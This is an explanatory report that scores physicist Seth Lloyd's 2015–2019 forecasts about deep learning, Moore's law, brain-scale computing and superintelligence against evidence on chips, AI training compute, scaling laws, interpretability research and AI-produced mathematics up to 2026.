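# Seth Lloyd's doubts about deep learning and near-term superintelligence, 2015–2019, checked against what happened

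## What Lloyd claimed, and how the claims can be scored

Seth Lloyd is a professor at MIT who works on quantum computing and the physics of computation. In 1993 he published an early practical design for a quantum computer. Between 2015 and 2019 he also wrote and spoke about artificial intelligence for a general audience, mostly as a sceptic. He thought that deep learning was shallow, that computer chips were running into physical limits, and that no machine superintelligence was near. His own group had worked in a related area for years, designing quantum versions of standard machine-learning methods.

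Deep learning is the training of artificial neural networks with many layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a table of adjustable weights W and applies a simple nonlinear function f. The output, f(Wx), becomes the next layer's input. Training starts with weights that produce meaningless output and adjusts them in small steps, over many examples, to reduce the errors.

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows roughly a thousandfold in twenty years. Lloyd uses the name more loosely, for the doubling of computer power in general. This difference matters later in the report, because computer power can keep growing in other ways when transistors stop shrinking.

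A superintelligence would be a machine that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The singularity is a supposed point at which technical progress, driven by self-improving machines, outpaces human understanding. Lloyd credits the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who he says extrapolated from exponential trends in the 1950s. The physicist Sean Carroll, on his podcast site Preposterous Universe, describes only an offhand remark to a colleague. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the singularity and gave it a date. He predicted in 2005 that it would arrive by midcentury, according to The New Republic's *The Prophet*, and has since written of minds extended "many millions-fold by 2045". Lloyd was arguing against Kurzweil's hope, and equally against the fear of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk that a superintelligence would turn on its makers.

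### Three texts

The earliest of the three is a short essay, *Shallow Learning*, which the online magazine Edge published in 2015. Most of it concerns surveillance. Lloyd observes that much of the world's machine "thinking" is done by companies such as Amazon and Google, which sift personal data to sell things. He puts their combined computing power at about an exaflop, a billion billion operations per second, or roughly one smartphone's worth for every person on earth. He presents deep learning as the current fad. When he first heard the name, he hoped for machines that would reveal something about truth, beauty and love, and he was disappointed to learn that "deep" described only the stack of layers. He judges the method "informationally broad" but "conceptually shallow".

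Lloyd never uses the word "understanding" in the essay, and he does not say what a concept is. He comes closest when he remarks that computers can now tell people what their own neural networks knew all along. On that reading, a shallow system recovers, at great expense, distinctions people already make, and it would stop being shallow once it produced ideas people did not have. This is a better test than whether a machine "really understands", a question Lloyd did not raise and evidence may never settle.

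Lloyd also makes a concession that fits poorly with the essay's title. He grants that researchers in the 1980s were right when they promised that neural networks would read handwriting once they had much larger computers and millions of examples instead of thousands. He ends by discussing the claim, then in circulation, that an exascale supercomputer (one that runs at an exaflop) would solve the mysteries of the human brain. He jokes that it is more likely to develop "a splitting headache" and ask for coffee, which implies a prediction that it probably won't solve them.

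Lloyd's second text, "Wrong, but More Relevant Than Ever", is the opening chapter of *Possible Minds* (2019), a collection of twenty-five essays on AI edited by the literary agent John Brockman. Slate ran an adaptation in February 2019, *Norbert Wiener's Human Use of Human Beings is more relevant than ever*. The adaptation's forecasts match those in a pre-publication manuscript of the book, then called *Deep Thinking*, which the archive Epstein Exposed posted in 2025. The chapter is about Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control through feedback. Lloyd uses Wiener's record of predictions to argue that people should take the singularity "with a grain of salt".

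In early 2019, Lloyd treated the general slowdown of Moore's law as still to come. He wrote that its advances were "starting to run into limits imposed by basic physics" and that processor clock speeds had stopped rising years before, but he also wrote of the choices programmers would face "once Moore's law starts slowing down". The only date he gave for its end was "eventually". Despite these limits, he expected computers to match the brain's raw power, by crude measures, within two to four decades. He argued in the chapter that this power would not be enough, because brains are intricate, software improves slowly and machines, like people, have to be taught.

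Four years after calling deep learning conceptually shallow, Lloyd called its methods "startlingly effective" and credited them with what Wiener called Gestalt, such as recognising a tilted circle even though it looks like an ellipse. He now complained that the methods reproduced only one aspect of human intelligence, pattern recognition, and that a robot still could not tidy a room. In a closing passage of the manuscript that Slate left out, Lloyd supposed that Wiener would regard machine intelligence as evolving alongside human intelligence and posing no threat to it.

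Lloyd made his firmest forecasts in a talk at a small meeting in Morris, Connecticut. Edge published the talk, *Communal Intelligence*, with the discussion that followed on 28 October 2019, and documents the full meeting in *The Possible Minds Conference*. Early in the talk, Lloyd agrees with Wilczek, a physicist at the meeting, that no singularity will take place "anytime soon". Later he predicts, without that qualifier, that there will not be one. The idea that people will create a malign AI that takes over society "just seems silly" to him, because he thinks "centuries" will pass before such an AI might exist, which leaves plenty of time to make it safe. He expected people to gradually absorb cleverer devices into communal life, much as they had absorbed writing and printing. He worried instead about companies spying on their customers and what a government might do with the same data,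 which he saw as nearer dangers.

These are spoken remarks, so it would be unfair to hold Lloyd to their exact wording. Still, he offered "centuries" as his own estimate, to a room that included Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, and the philosopher David Chalmers. In the discussion he also conceded that deep neural networks were already helping to design the next generation of programming systems, and that this was "not some science fiction", but the rest of the talk makes little use of this point.

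Lloyd returned to the subject at least once, in *EP79 Seth Lloyd on Our Quantum Universe*, an episode of The Jim Rutt Show dated 24 September 2020. He told the host that machine learning had disappointed for decades and then, within the past five to ten years, had done very unexpected things. According to the show's *Transcript of Episode 79*, he thought it had crossed a threshold as data grew, computers became more powerful and methods improved. He still would not get into a car that such a system was driving through the streets at speed. While discussing quantum computers, he also dismissed technological prediction in general as a fool's occupation. He was more generous to deep learning than he had been in 2015 and credited scale with part of its progress, but he did not revise his 2019 forecasts.

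Lloyd appears to have made no public prediction about superintelligence since 2019. *From Quantum Computing to Free Will*, 632nm's summary of a later podcast interview with him, covers quantum information, neural networks and human decision-making, and 632nm's chapter list adds quantum machine learning and consciousness. Neither the summary nor the chapter list contains a forecast about AI, and Lloyd's opinion of the systems of 2026 is unknown.

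### The claims and the scoring rule

The table sets out the claims that evidence can bear on. The calendar years are simple arithmetic from the date of each text.

| Claim, in Lloyd's words where possible | Text | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning is "conceptually shallow" | Essay, 2015 | None; present tense |
| An exascale computer will not solve "the mysteries of the human brain" | Essay, 2015 | None |
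| Moore's law will slow and then "grind to a halt" | Chapter, February 2019 | "Eventually" |
| Raw computing power will match the brain's | Chapter, February 2019 | "Two to four decades": 2039 to 2059 |
| Robots with a human range of movement are "still far away" | Chapter, February 2019 | None |
| Computers will not bootstrap themselves rapidly, because learning is "hard and slow" for them too | Chapter, February 2019 | None |
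| The best chess players are "humans working together with computers" | Chapter, February 2019 | None; present tense |
| Moore's law is "fragmenting" into different kinds of systems | Talk, October 2019 | Already under way |
| Machines will match the brain's operations and memory | Talk, October 2019 | "Half century or so": about 2069 |
| There will be no singularity | Talk, October 2019 | None; earlier in the talk, not "anytime soon" |
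| A malign AI able to take over society is "centuries" away | Talk, October 2019 | Not before about 2200 |

Lloyd didn't give a probability for any of these claims. Chalmers showed why that matters in the discussion after the talk. When Wilczek said that nothing makes a singularity inevitable, Chalmers replied that even a 10 percent chance would make it interesting. We can't tell from Lloyd's statement that there will be no singularity whether he put the odds at one in a thousand or one in five, which would call for very different amounts of preparation.

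We judge each prediction separately from the reason Lloyd gave for it, because one can be right when the other is wrong. Each is scored "borne out", "failed", "mixed" (part of it held) or "open" (its date has not come, or nobody can judge it yet). If there is no superintelligence in December 2026, that would agree with Lloyd's prediction, but it wouldn't support his argument about chips if computing power had kept growing. He could also be right that chips slowed and wrong about what followed. He gets credit for points he conceded in advance, as he did over handwriting and brain-scale hardware, and critics can't then use those points to refute him.

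Some of Lloyd's claims have no end date. "No singularity" could be proved wrong any day, but no amount of waiting will fully confirm it. "Centuries" could also be proved wrong early, but it can't be confirmed before about 2200. Both stay open until something refutes them, though evidence in the meantime can make them more or less plausible. For advice such as "a grain of salt", only the argument behind it is scored.

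Present-tense statements, like Lloyd's about chess, are also hard to score because they may have been true when he made them and false soon after. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman complained of this in a comment that Edge published with the conference. He was puzzled by how often people spoke of what AI "cannot do", when the new AI was less than ten years old and such statements were "dated almost before they are uttered". If they were about the next thirty years, he added, nobody had defended them. He also recalled his teacher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who said in the 1950s that computers would never understand language, then immediately explained that by "never" he meant at least fifty years. It is fair to score Lloyd's "centuries" as stated, since he chose the unit, though he may have been expressing a strong feeling of distance, as Bar-Hillel was with "never".

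### What the history supports

The argument from history in Lloyd's 2019 chapter is the only one of his arguments that would apply to any forecast about any technology. It should be judged before the specific arguments, because its strength determines how much his case depends on them.

Lloyd's evidence is good. Wiener expected the price of a computer to fall from hundreds of thousands of dollars to tens of thousands, and didn't foresee the rapid growth in computing power that followed the transistor. He expected chess programs to look two or three moves ahead, but within half a century a computer had beaten the world champion. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, was too optimistic. After the field's first successes, he declared that machines would within twenty years do "any work a man can do", which they did not. Wiener was too optimistic about artificial limbs wired to the wearer's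 nerves, which he thought were imminent but which were still in the very early stages seventy years later. Lloyd adds his own experience of building quantum computers, where some steps he expected to be easy turned out to be impossible, and vice versa.

So experts make large errors in both directions, and anyone forecasting AI should spread the odds widely, over early dates as well as late ones. Lloyd warns about only one of these errors. He writes that Wiener's lapses suggest caution about the singularity, and that the difficulty of prediction should warn people against "overestimating" what information processing can do. But Wiener's largest lapse was to underestimate it, which is a reason to worry at least as much about being surprised by fast progress.

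Lloyd has a partial defence, because wide uncertainty is a fair reply to a date as precise and confident as Kurzweil's 2045. His own examples do not neatly fit a second defence he might offer, that forecasters were too timid about hardware and too bold about minds, and that superintelligence is a question about minds. Chess was a question about minds by the standards of 1948, and Wiener was too timid about it. Handwriting was also a question about minds, and the optimists of the 1980s turned out to be right about it. A handful of cases that one author picked for an essay could not establish such a pattern anyway.

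The defence also doesn't support the forecasts Lloyd made eight months later. If technological prediction is as "chancy" as he says, then so is his forecast of "centuries". That forecast is also bolder than Kurzweil's, because it rules out every date in the next two hundred years, while Kurzweil picks one. Lloyd's general premise holds, and it supports doubt that a singularity will arrive on schedule, but not confidence that none is coming. For that confidence he needs reasons specific to computers and to learning, the first of which is the physics of the chip.

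## Moore's law and the growth of computing power

### Heat and leaking current

A processor's transistors can switch once per tick of its clock, and each switch turns a little energy into heat. The switching power is roughly P = CV²f, where C is the capacitance the circuit has to charge, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. For decades engineers could safely raise f because smaller transistors also ran at lower voltages. Suppose every dimension and the voltage shrink to 0.7 of their old value, and the clock runs 1/0.7 times as fast. Each transistor then draws half the power and takes up half the area, so the heat per square millimetre doesn't change. Engineers call this Dennard scaling. According to Wikipedia's article *Moore's law*, the Intel executive David House worked out in 1975 that chip performance would double about every 18 months with no increase in power.

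Eventually the voltage stopped falling. As a transistor switches off at room temperature, its current drops at most tenfold for every 60 millivolts, so a transistor that runs on too little voltage leaks even when off. With the voltage fixed, the same shrink and speed-up double the heat per square millimetre. Lloyd dates the end of rising clock speeds to about 2003, at roughly three gigahertz, and says that faster chips would have melted. Manufacturers instead put several processors on each chip and ran them in parallel.

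Tunnelling is a separate problem. An electron behaves partly like a wave, and the wave fades inside an insulator instead of stopping at its edge, so some electrons get through if the insulator is thin enough. The chance of this falls roughly as e^(−2κd), where d is the insulator's thickness and κ depends on how strongly the material resists the electron. Because the thickness is in the exponent, removing about 0.2 nanometres (roughly the width of an atom) of silicon dioxide, the traditional insulator, lets through about ten times as much current.

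Lloyd expected leakage to become serious in transistors smaller than about five nanometres, where wiring also becomes more difficult and random variation in the number of electrons adds noise. The chips now sold as "3-nanometre" and "2-nanometre" don't refute him, because those names refer to generations of manufacturing, known as nodes, and no longer measure any part of the transistor.

### Whether the slowdown came

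The strict version of Moore's law concerns how many transistors fit on a chip. Much of the evidence comes from manufacturers, who have reason to present their gains as large. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, says its 7-nanometre node packed logic circuits three times as densely as its 16-nanometre node. It reports smaller gains since then, with the N3E version of its 3-nanometre node about 1.6 times as dense as its 5-nanometre node, and its 2-nanometre node 1.2 times as dense as N3E.

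The 3-nanometre generation went into volume production in 2022 and the 2-nanometre generation in 2025. Doubling every two years would have multiplied density by 2.8 over those three years. TSMC's next full step, A14, is due in 2028 and increases density by a little more than 20 percent. If it arrives on time, density will have grown by a factor of about 1.45 in six years, compared with 8 under Moore's law. A13, a version of A14 that TSMC (2026) announced for 2029, saves another 6 percent of the area. The A16 node has been delayed from 2026 to 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029*.

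Laboratory chips are more advanced than those in production, but their progress has slowed too. In June 2026 IBM unveiled a research chip with nearly 100 billion transistors in the area of a fingernail (IBM, 2026). That is nearly twice the density of the chip it showed in 2021, so doubling took about five years.

On-chip memory (SRAM) has been even harder to shrink than logic. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, cites a 2021 analysis of three generations of Google's chips. At 7 nanometres, a square millimetre held only about a fifth of the memory that ideal scaling from 65 nanometres would have given. The energy needed for arithmetic had fallen by a factor of 2.1 to 4.3 since the older node used for comparison, but the energy needed to send a signal along a wire had fallen by less than a factor of two. The transistor design that TSMC adopted at 2 nanometres has since helped it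 reach a record memory density, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025).

The cost of a transistor has followed a similar pattern. Milind Shah of Google told an industry conference in 2023 that the cost per transistor had stopped falling at the 28-nanometre node, which Nvidia was using in 2012. The chip executive Zvi Or-Bach reported the remark. He had predicted the same in 2014, and his company promotes an alternative to shrinking transistors. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that the cost is rising, from about $5.40 per billion transistors for a large AI chip at the 5-nanometre node to about $11 at A16. His proprietary model relies on many assumptions, and he is more confident that the cost is rising than in the exact figures.

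Lloyd was therefore right that progress would slow, and broadly right about why. It is not yet clear whether progress will then "grind to a halt", as he also forecast, because manufacturers plan further nodes up to 2029.

### Why AI computing grew anyway

Nvidia's AI chips improved about a thousandfold in the decade when transistors stopped getting cheaper. Bill Dally, the company's chief scientist, broke the gain into its parts in an August 2023 conference talk, *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023). He compared a 2012 chip that performed about 4 trillion operations per second with the H100, which performed 4,000 trillion. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) updated the figures that November and added the B200, at 20,000 trillion.

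| Source of the gain | Ten years, to the H100 | Twelve years, to the B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Larger chip | none | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 (Dally rounds to 5,000) |

The largest factor comes from using shorter numbers. Neural networks tolerate rounding well, so a chip can store a weight in 8 bits, or even 4, instead of 32. Dally gives energy figures for an older chip manufacturing process, on which multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2.

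Complex instructions reduce the energy used to prepare for arithmetic. Before a chip can calculate anything, it has to fetch and decode an instruction and collect the numbers, which uses about 30 picojoules. If the instruction is a single multiplication and addition, which uses 1.5 picojoules, the overhead is 2,000 percent. An instruction that multiplies whole blocks of numbers spreads the same preparation over far more arithmetic, cutting the overhead to about 20 percent. Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero, which doubles the speed if programmers have first removed half of a network's weights in a regular pattern.

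Dally's breakdown probably understates what Moore's law contributed. TSMC's density tripled between 16 and 7 nanometres alone, so his factor of 2.5 for all process changes since 28 nanometres can't measure the growth in the number of transistors. Denser transistors also made room on the chip for the circuits that complex instructions need. Real workloads seldom reach the peak speeds he gives for running a trained model, and a 4-bit operation does less than a 32-bit one. Even so, design changes accounted for most of the thousandfold gain.

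Some of those changes can't be repeated. Numbers already down to 4 bits can't be halved many more times, and eliminating the remaining 16 percent overhead on the best instructions would gain at most 16 percent. In 2024, Dally still expected another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better handling of zeros, number formats and data movement.

Better chips explain only a small part of the growth in training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 3,100-fold over five years. Performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, which would be about 7.3-fold over five years. Dividing the first figure by the second leaves a factor of about 425 that cheaper computation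 doesn't explain.

Most of that factor comes from spending more money on chips and longer training runs. Epoch AI found that training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year, or 5.4-fold over five years, which leaves roughly 80-fold for using more chips at once. It separately estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, or about 525-fold over five years, which is close enough to 425 to support this explanation. The example is approximate because the 49 percent comes from only three years of sales, and Epoch AI gives a range of 36 to 66 percent. The unexplained factor would be about 670 at 36 percent and 250 at 66 percent.

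At 49 percent a year, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. Epoch multiplies each chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it processes, so switching to shorter numbers doesn't inflate the result. Moore's law has slowed sharply in its strict sense, but in Lloyd's loose sense of the name it has continued for AI chips.

Lloyd compared exponential growth to an atomic explosion, which lasts only until the fuel runs out. He was right about smaller transistors, but the AI industry found other sources of growth in chip design and investment, and those may run short as well. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because developers would do better to wait for improved chips and methods. It estimates that the trend towards longer runs will reach this limit around 2027. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion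 a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output, according to Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The leading companies have lately quadrupled their computing power each year, partly by taking a larger share of the world's supply. Once that share stops growing, investment would have to more than double every year to keep up the pace. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

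### Matching the brain

In the October 2019 talk, Lloyd multiplied the brain's 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, by 100 signals a second to estimate its speed at 10^17 operations per second. He put its memory at about 10^15 bits, or one bit per synapse. He expected computers to take decades to match the brain.

By these measures, Lloyd's forecast had already come true. Summit, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee launched in 2018, had a peak speed of about 2 × 10^17 operations per second and roughly 2 × 10^16 bits of working memory. Lloyd might have meant ordinary computers, but in the talk he spoke of "beautiful, huge new devices", a description that fits Summit. The forecast also conflicts with his 2015 essay, in which he credited the big internet companies with an exaflop, ten times his later figure for the brain. He was right that conventional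 processors alone wouldn't reach that level, since nearly all of Summit's speed came from graphics chips.

A single rack of Nvidia's GB200 system, which holds 72 graphics chips, performs 7.2 × 10^17 operations per second in training, according to Dally. That is seven times Lloyd's figure. The graphics chips have only about 1.1 × 10^14 bits of memory, so matching the brain's memory would take about nine racks. Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre Epoch knows of, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the whole site would perform about 1.5 × 10^21 per second, or 15,000 times Lloyd's figure.

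Other estimates for the brain vary widely. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith surveyed them in 2020 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* The method closest to Lloyd's gave 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. The range extends that low largely because neurons on average fire far less often than 100 times a second. Carlsmith thought 10^15, a speed one H100 can reach, was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, and he put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed below 10 percent.

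Arithmetic speed doesn't measure how quickly a machine can move data. If a machine had to read Lloyd's 10^15 bits a hundred times a second, it would need to move 10^17 bits per second. The graphics chips in a GB200 rack can read about 4.6 × 10^15 bits per second from their memory, so this would take about 22 racks, even though one is fast enough at arithmetic. Counts like Lloyd's also treat a synapse as simple, performing one operation per signal, although a real synapse changes with use and responds to the chemistry around it. Most importantly, they leave out the software. Carlsmith's estimates assume that the right program exists, and he warned that writing it might be very hard.

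We score this forecast as mixed because machines matched the brain by Lloyd's crude measures, but decades earlier than he expected. This doesn't refute his wider case, since he had already argued that raw computing power wouldn't be enough.

### Special chips, energy, brain simulation and software

Lloyd's claim that Moore's law was "fragmenting" into different kinds of hardware has proved correct for digital chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists more than 180 designs for AI work. Shipments of one family, the TPUs that Google designs with Broadcom, doubled in one quarter of 2026 to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. But the market is less varied than the number of designs suggests, since Nvidia received about 80 percent of the spending that Epoch tracked in the last quarter of 2025.

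The less conventional machines on Lloyd's list have contributed little to the growth of computing power so far. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate the way neurons signal, remain mostly a research subject. Lloyd expected quantum computers to become one tool among several, and whether they will is still open. He has been cautious about his own field. Asked in 2024 when quantum computing would reach its full potential, he answered "10 years, plus or minus never", according to The Quantum Insider's *Brian Greene & Seth Lloyd*.

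At the 2019 meeting, Lloyd also said that the hard problem would be energy, not the number of operations. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the energy per operation has fallen from about 100 joules in the 1940s to around a trillionth of a joule, and argues that progress is flattening near a floor of about 100 femtojoules (a tenth of a trillionth of a joule). The floor depends on what counts as an operation. The H100 uses about 110 femtojoules per 8-bit operation, but an experimental Nvidia chip using 4-bit numbers at low voltage has reached about 10.

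OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, a more than ninefold increase. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold over the same two years, so efficiency less than doubled. Lloyd was right that energy would matter more and more, but energy limits have not yet stopped the growth in computing power, and Epoch expects money to become the main constraint within a few years.

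Lloyd joked that an exascale computer would not solve the mysteries of the brain, and we score that claim as borne out. Frontier, the first public machine to run at an exaflop, arrived in 2022. The Human Brain Project, a ten-year European programme with a budget of about €600 million, ended in 2023. Its founder, Henry Markram, had said in 2009 that a detailed simulation of the human brain was possible within ten years. The project produced detailed brain atlases and shared computing tools, but not that simulation. In 2025 a team including the Allen Institute in Seattle simulated a mouse's cortex, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and scientists with a faithful simulation of one would still have to explain why it behaves as it does.

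Lloyd was least accurate about software. In the 2019 chapter, he wrote that programs had "often failed to advance at all" while computers improved exponentially. His example was Microsoft Word, which he thought had been at its best in 1995. He may be right about Word, but the programs that train AI were improving quickly when he wrote. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Epoch AI's study of 231 models, found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months.

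Lloyd's claim failed for AI software. More recent estimates of software progress are higher but very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the computation needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of twofold to fiftyfold. One example is gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores much higher on a broad test of knowledge. Prices have also fallen quickly, partly because hardware got cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops five- to tenfold a year.

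Much of the improvement may come from better training data rather than cleverer programs. Some of it also depends on scale. In one experiment that Epoch describes, the transformer, the network design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design when trained with 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16. Lloyd had separated raw computing power from "sophisticated" computing power, but in this experiment the better program's advantage depended partly on how much raw power was used to train it.

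## Whether deep learning stayed shallow

### From handwritten digits to scaling laws

Lloyd's example of shallow learning, reading handwritten digits, was also an early case of neural networks improving because they got bigger. In the Edge essay, he writes of the promise that larger computers and millions of examples would be enough, "Now it is so." Researchers didn't have to wait for millions of digits. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a small network on 7,291 digits from American envelopes, and it misread about 5 percent of new ones. By the late 1990s banks were using the group's later networks to read cheques. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues applied the training method of the 1980s, almost unchanged, to networks with up to 12 million weights, running on graphics chips. They started with 60,000 digits and kept stretching and rotating them to make new examples. Their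 best network misread 35 digits out of 10,000.

Lloyd did not ask what else might yield to the same treatment. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI did, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that a language model's error falls along a smooth curve as the model, its training text and the computation grow. A scaling law is a formula for such a curve. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a well-known one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

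L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. L measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The 1.69 would remain no matter how large the model became, because text is partly unpredictable.

DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99. Chinchilla, a later model, used about as much computation but divided it differently, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. This difference raises the probability a model typically gives to the correct token only from about 13.6 to 14.4 percent, but Chinchilla answered over 67 percent of the questions on a broad test of knowledge correctly, compared with 60 percent for Gopher. Researchers at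 Epoch AI refitted the formula in 2024 and got different constants, though the curve kept the same general shape.

The formula also shows why scaling takes so much compute. Halving the second term takes about eight times as many weights, and halving the third takes about twelve times as much text. AI companies could keep scaling because their training compute was growing so fast.

Some people who had backed another approach have conceded the point. The mathematician Timothy Gowers runs a group in Cambridge that tried to make computers prove theorems by studying how people find proofs. Gowers (2026) writes in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* that language models can now prove interesting theorems "without the help of such insights as we have had".

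### Lloyd's theorem about simple functions

Large networks usually do well on new examples, even when they have more weights than training examples and could just memorise the training set. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) worked on this puzzle in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, which studies networks that sort strings of n bits into two classes. They drew the weights at random, did no training, and asked how many bits they would have to flip to change a network's answer.

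They proved that, for very wide networks of a common type and large n, changing the network's answer on a string of n bits takes on average at least √(n/(2π ln n)) well-chosen bit flips. The number of random flips needed grows in proportion to n, and was about n/3 in their simulations. For a string of 10,000 bits, that means at least about 13 well-chosen flips or about 3,300 random ones. With a rule picked at random from all the possible ways of sorting the strings, one well-chosen flip or two random ones would be enough.

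This is because each bit has little influence on the output. The network's answer depends on whether its output is above or below zero, and flipping one bit shifts the output by an amount proportional to 1/√n. The shifts go in both directions and partly cancel, so the total shift after h flips is proportional to √(h/n). Pushing a typical output across zero therefore takes a number of flips proportional to n.

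"Simple" in this theorem means that small changes to the input rarely change the output, which is a narrower idea than being easy to describe. The rule "answer yes if the number of ones is even" is very easy to describe, but flipping any single bit changes its answer, and random networks almost never produce it.

When Lloyd called deep learning "shallow", he was criticizing what trained systems learn. The theorem is about networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, so it doesn't show whether training gives a network concepts. A bias towards simple rules may even help a network learn something real. De Palma and colleagues point out that the patterns in real data are usually simple too, so a simple rule that fits the examples is more likely to be right about new ones. A simple rule can also be deep, as Newton's law of gravity is. De Palma and colleagues also trained networks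 on handwritten digits, and the pictures that the networks classified correctly lay further from the boundary between answers than the ones they got wrong.

### Whether networks form concepts

"Conceptually shallow" could mean that networks form no concepts internally, that they fail outside familiar patterns, or that they give people no deep insight. Evidence can count for or against each claim.

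The best evidence that networks do form concepts comes from experiments in which researchers change a model's internal activity and see how its answers change. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To find patterns of activity that matched recognisable ideas, they used a second, more readable network trained to imitate parts of the model. One pattern stood for Texas, which the question never mentions. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. So it had reached Austin at least partly by identifying the state as Texas, not just by recalling that the words Dallas and Austin often appear together.

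The same team found that before the model began a line of rhyming verse, possible rhymes for the end of that line were already active. But the method gave the team a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the readable copy misses part of what the real model computes.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a very different result in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force of gravity on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fit its predictions. If the network had learned Newton's law, the formula should have made the force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The formulas they found made no physical sense and differed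 between samples of solar systems.

This is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't prove understanding. It is weaker evidence that networks can't form concepts, because this one could do its original job without the concept of force. Kepler, similarly, described the planets' orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them. The Anthropic experiments show that at least one large language model formed and used intermediate concepts, so the claim that networks have none is false. Researchers still have to test whether a given network has a particular concept.

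### Easy questions that still go wrong

In 2024 it was still easy to find models that failed when a familiar problem changed slightly. Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *GSM-Symbolic* that adding one irrelevant statement to school arithmetic problems cut models' accuracy by up to 65 percent.

It is much harder to find easy questions that the models of late 2026 get wrong. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. Those five averaged 85.8 percent when they had to answer consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question, and weaker models did far worse.

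Much of the drop for the best models is arithmetic. A model that is right 97 percent of the time would get four independent questions in a row right about 89 percent of the time. The questions are also harder for AI than a random sample of easy ones, because the researchers built the test from questions that at least one of five earlier models got wrong. Easy questions can also be familiar, so the exam measures reliability more directly than the ability to cope with new situations. Even so, a person who could prove new theorems would not miscount mugs this often.

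Kelly and colleagues found that 73 percent of wrong answers involved visual perception, and that extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. This is unexpected on Lloyd's account, because pattern recognition was the one part of intelligence he credited to deep learning.

Unsolved mathematical problems are a better test of how networks handle unfamiliar problems, because no training data contains the answers. By that test, the claim that networks fail outside familiar patterns no longer holds, although they are still unreliable on some easy tasks.

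### New mathematics and human insight

The Unique Games Conjecture concerns puzzles made of many constraints, each linking two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. It is easy to check whether all the constraints can be satisfied at once. The conjecture was that it is extremely hard to tell puzzles in which some solution satisfies almost all the constraints from puzzles in which no solution satisfies more than a few. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone result when they heard rumours of an AI proof.

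OpenAI released that proof on 6 October 2026, among 372 mathematical results, with a version for the proof-checking program Lean. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, texted her first reactions to her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who quotes them in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She thought the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without help from AI. But she wrote that the proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code", unlike those used in the field, and that there was "a lot for us to learn from the aliens". A code here is a way of writing down a value with so much redundancy that a few spot checks can expose a false one.

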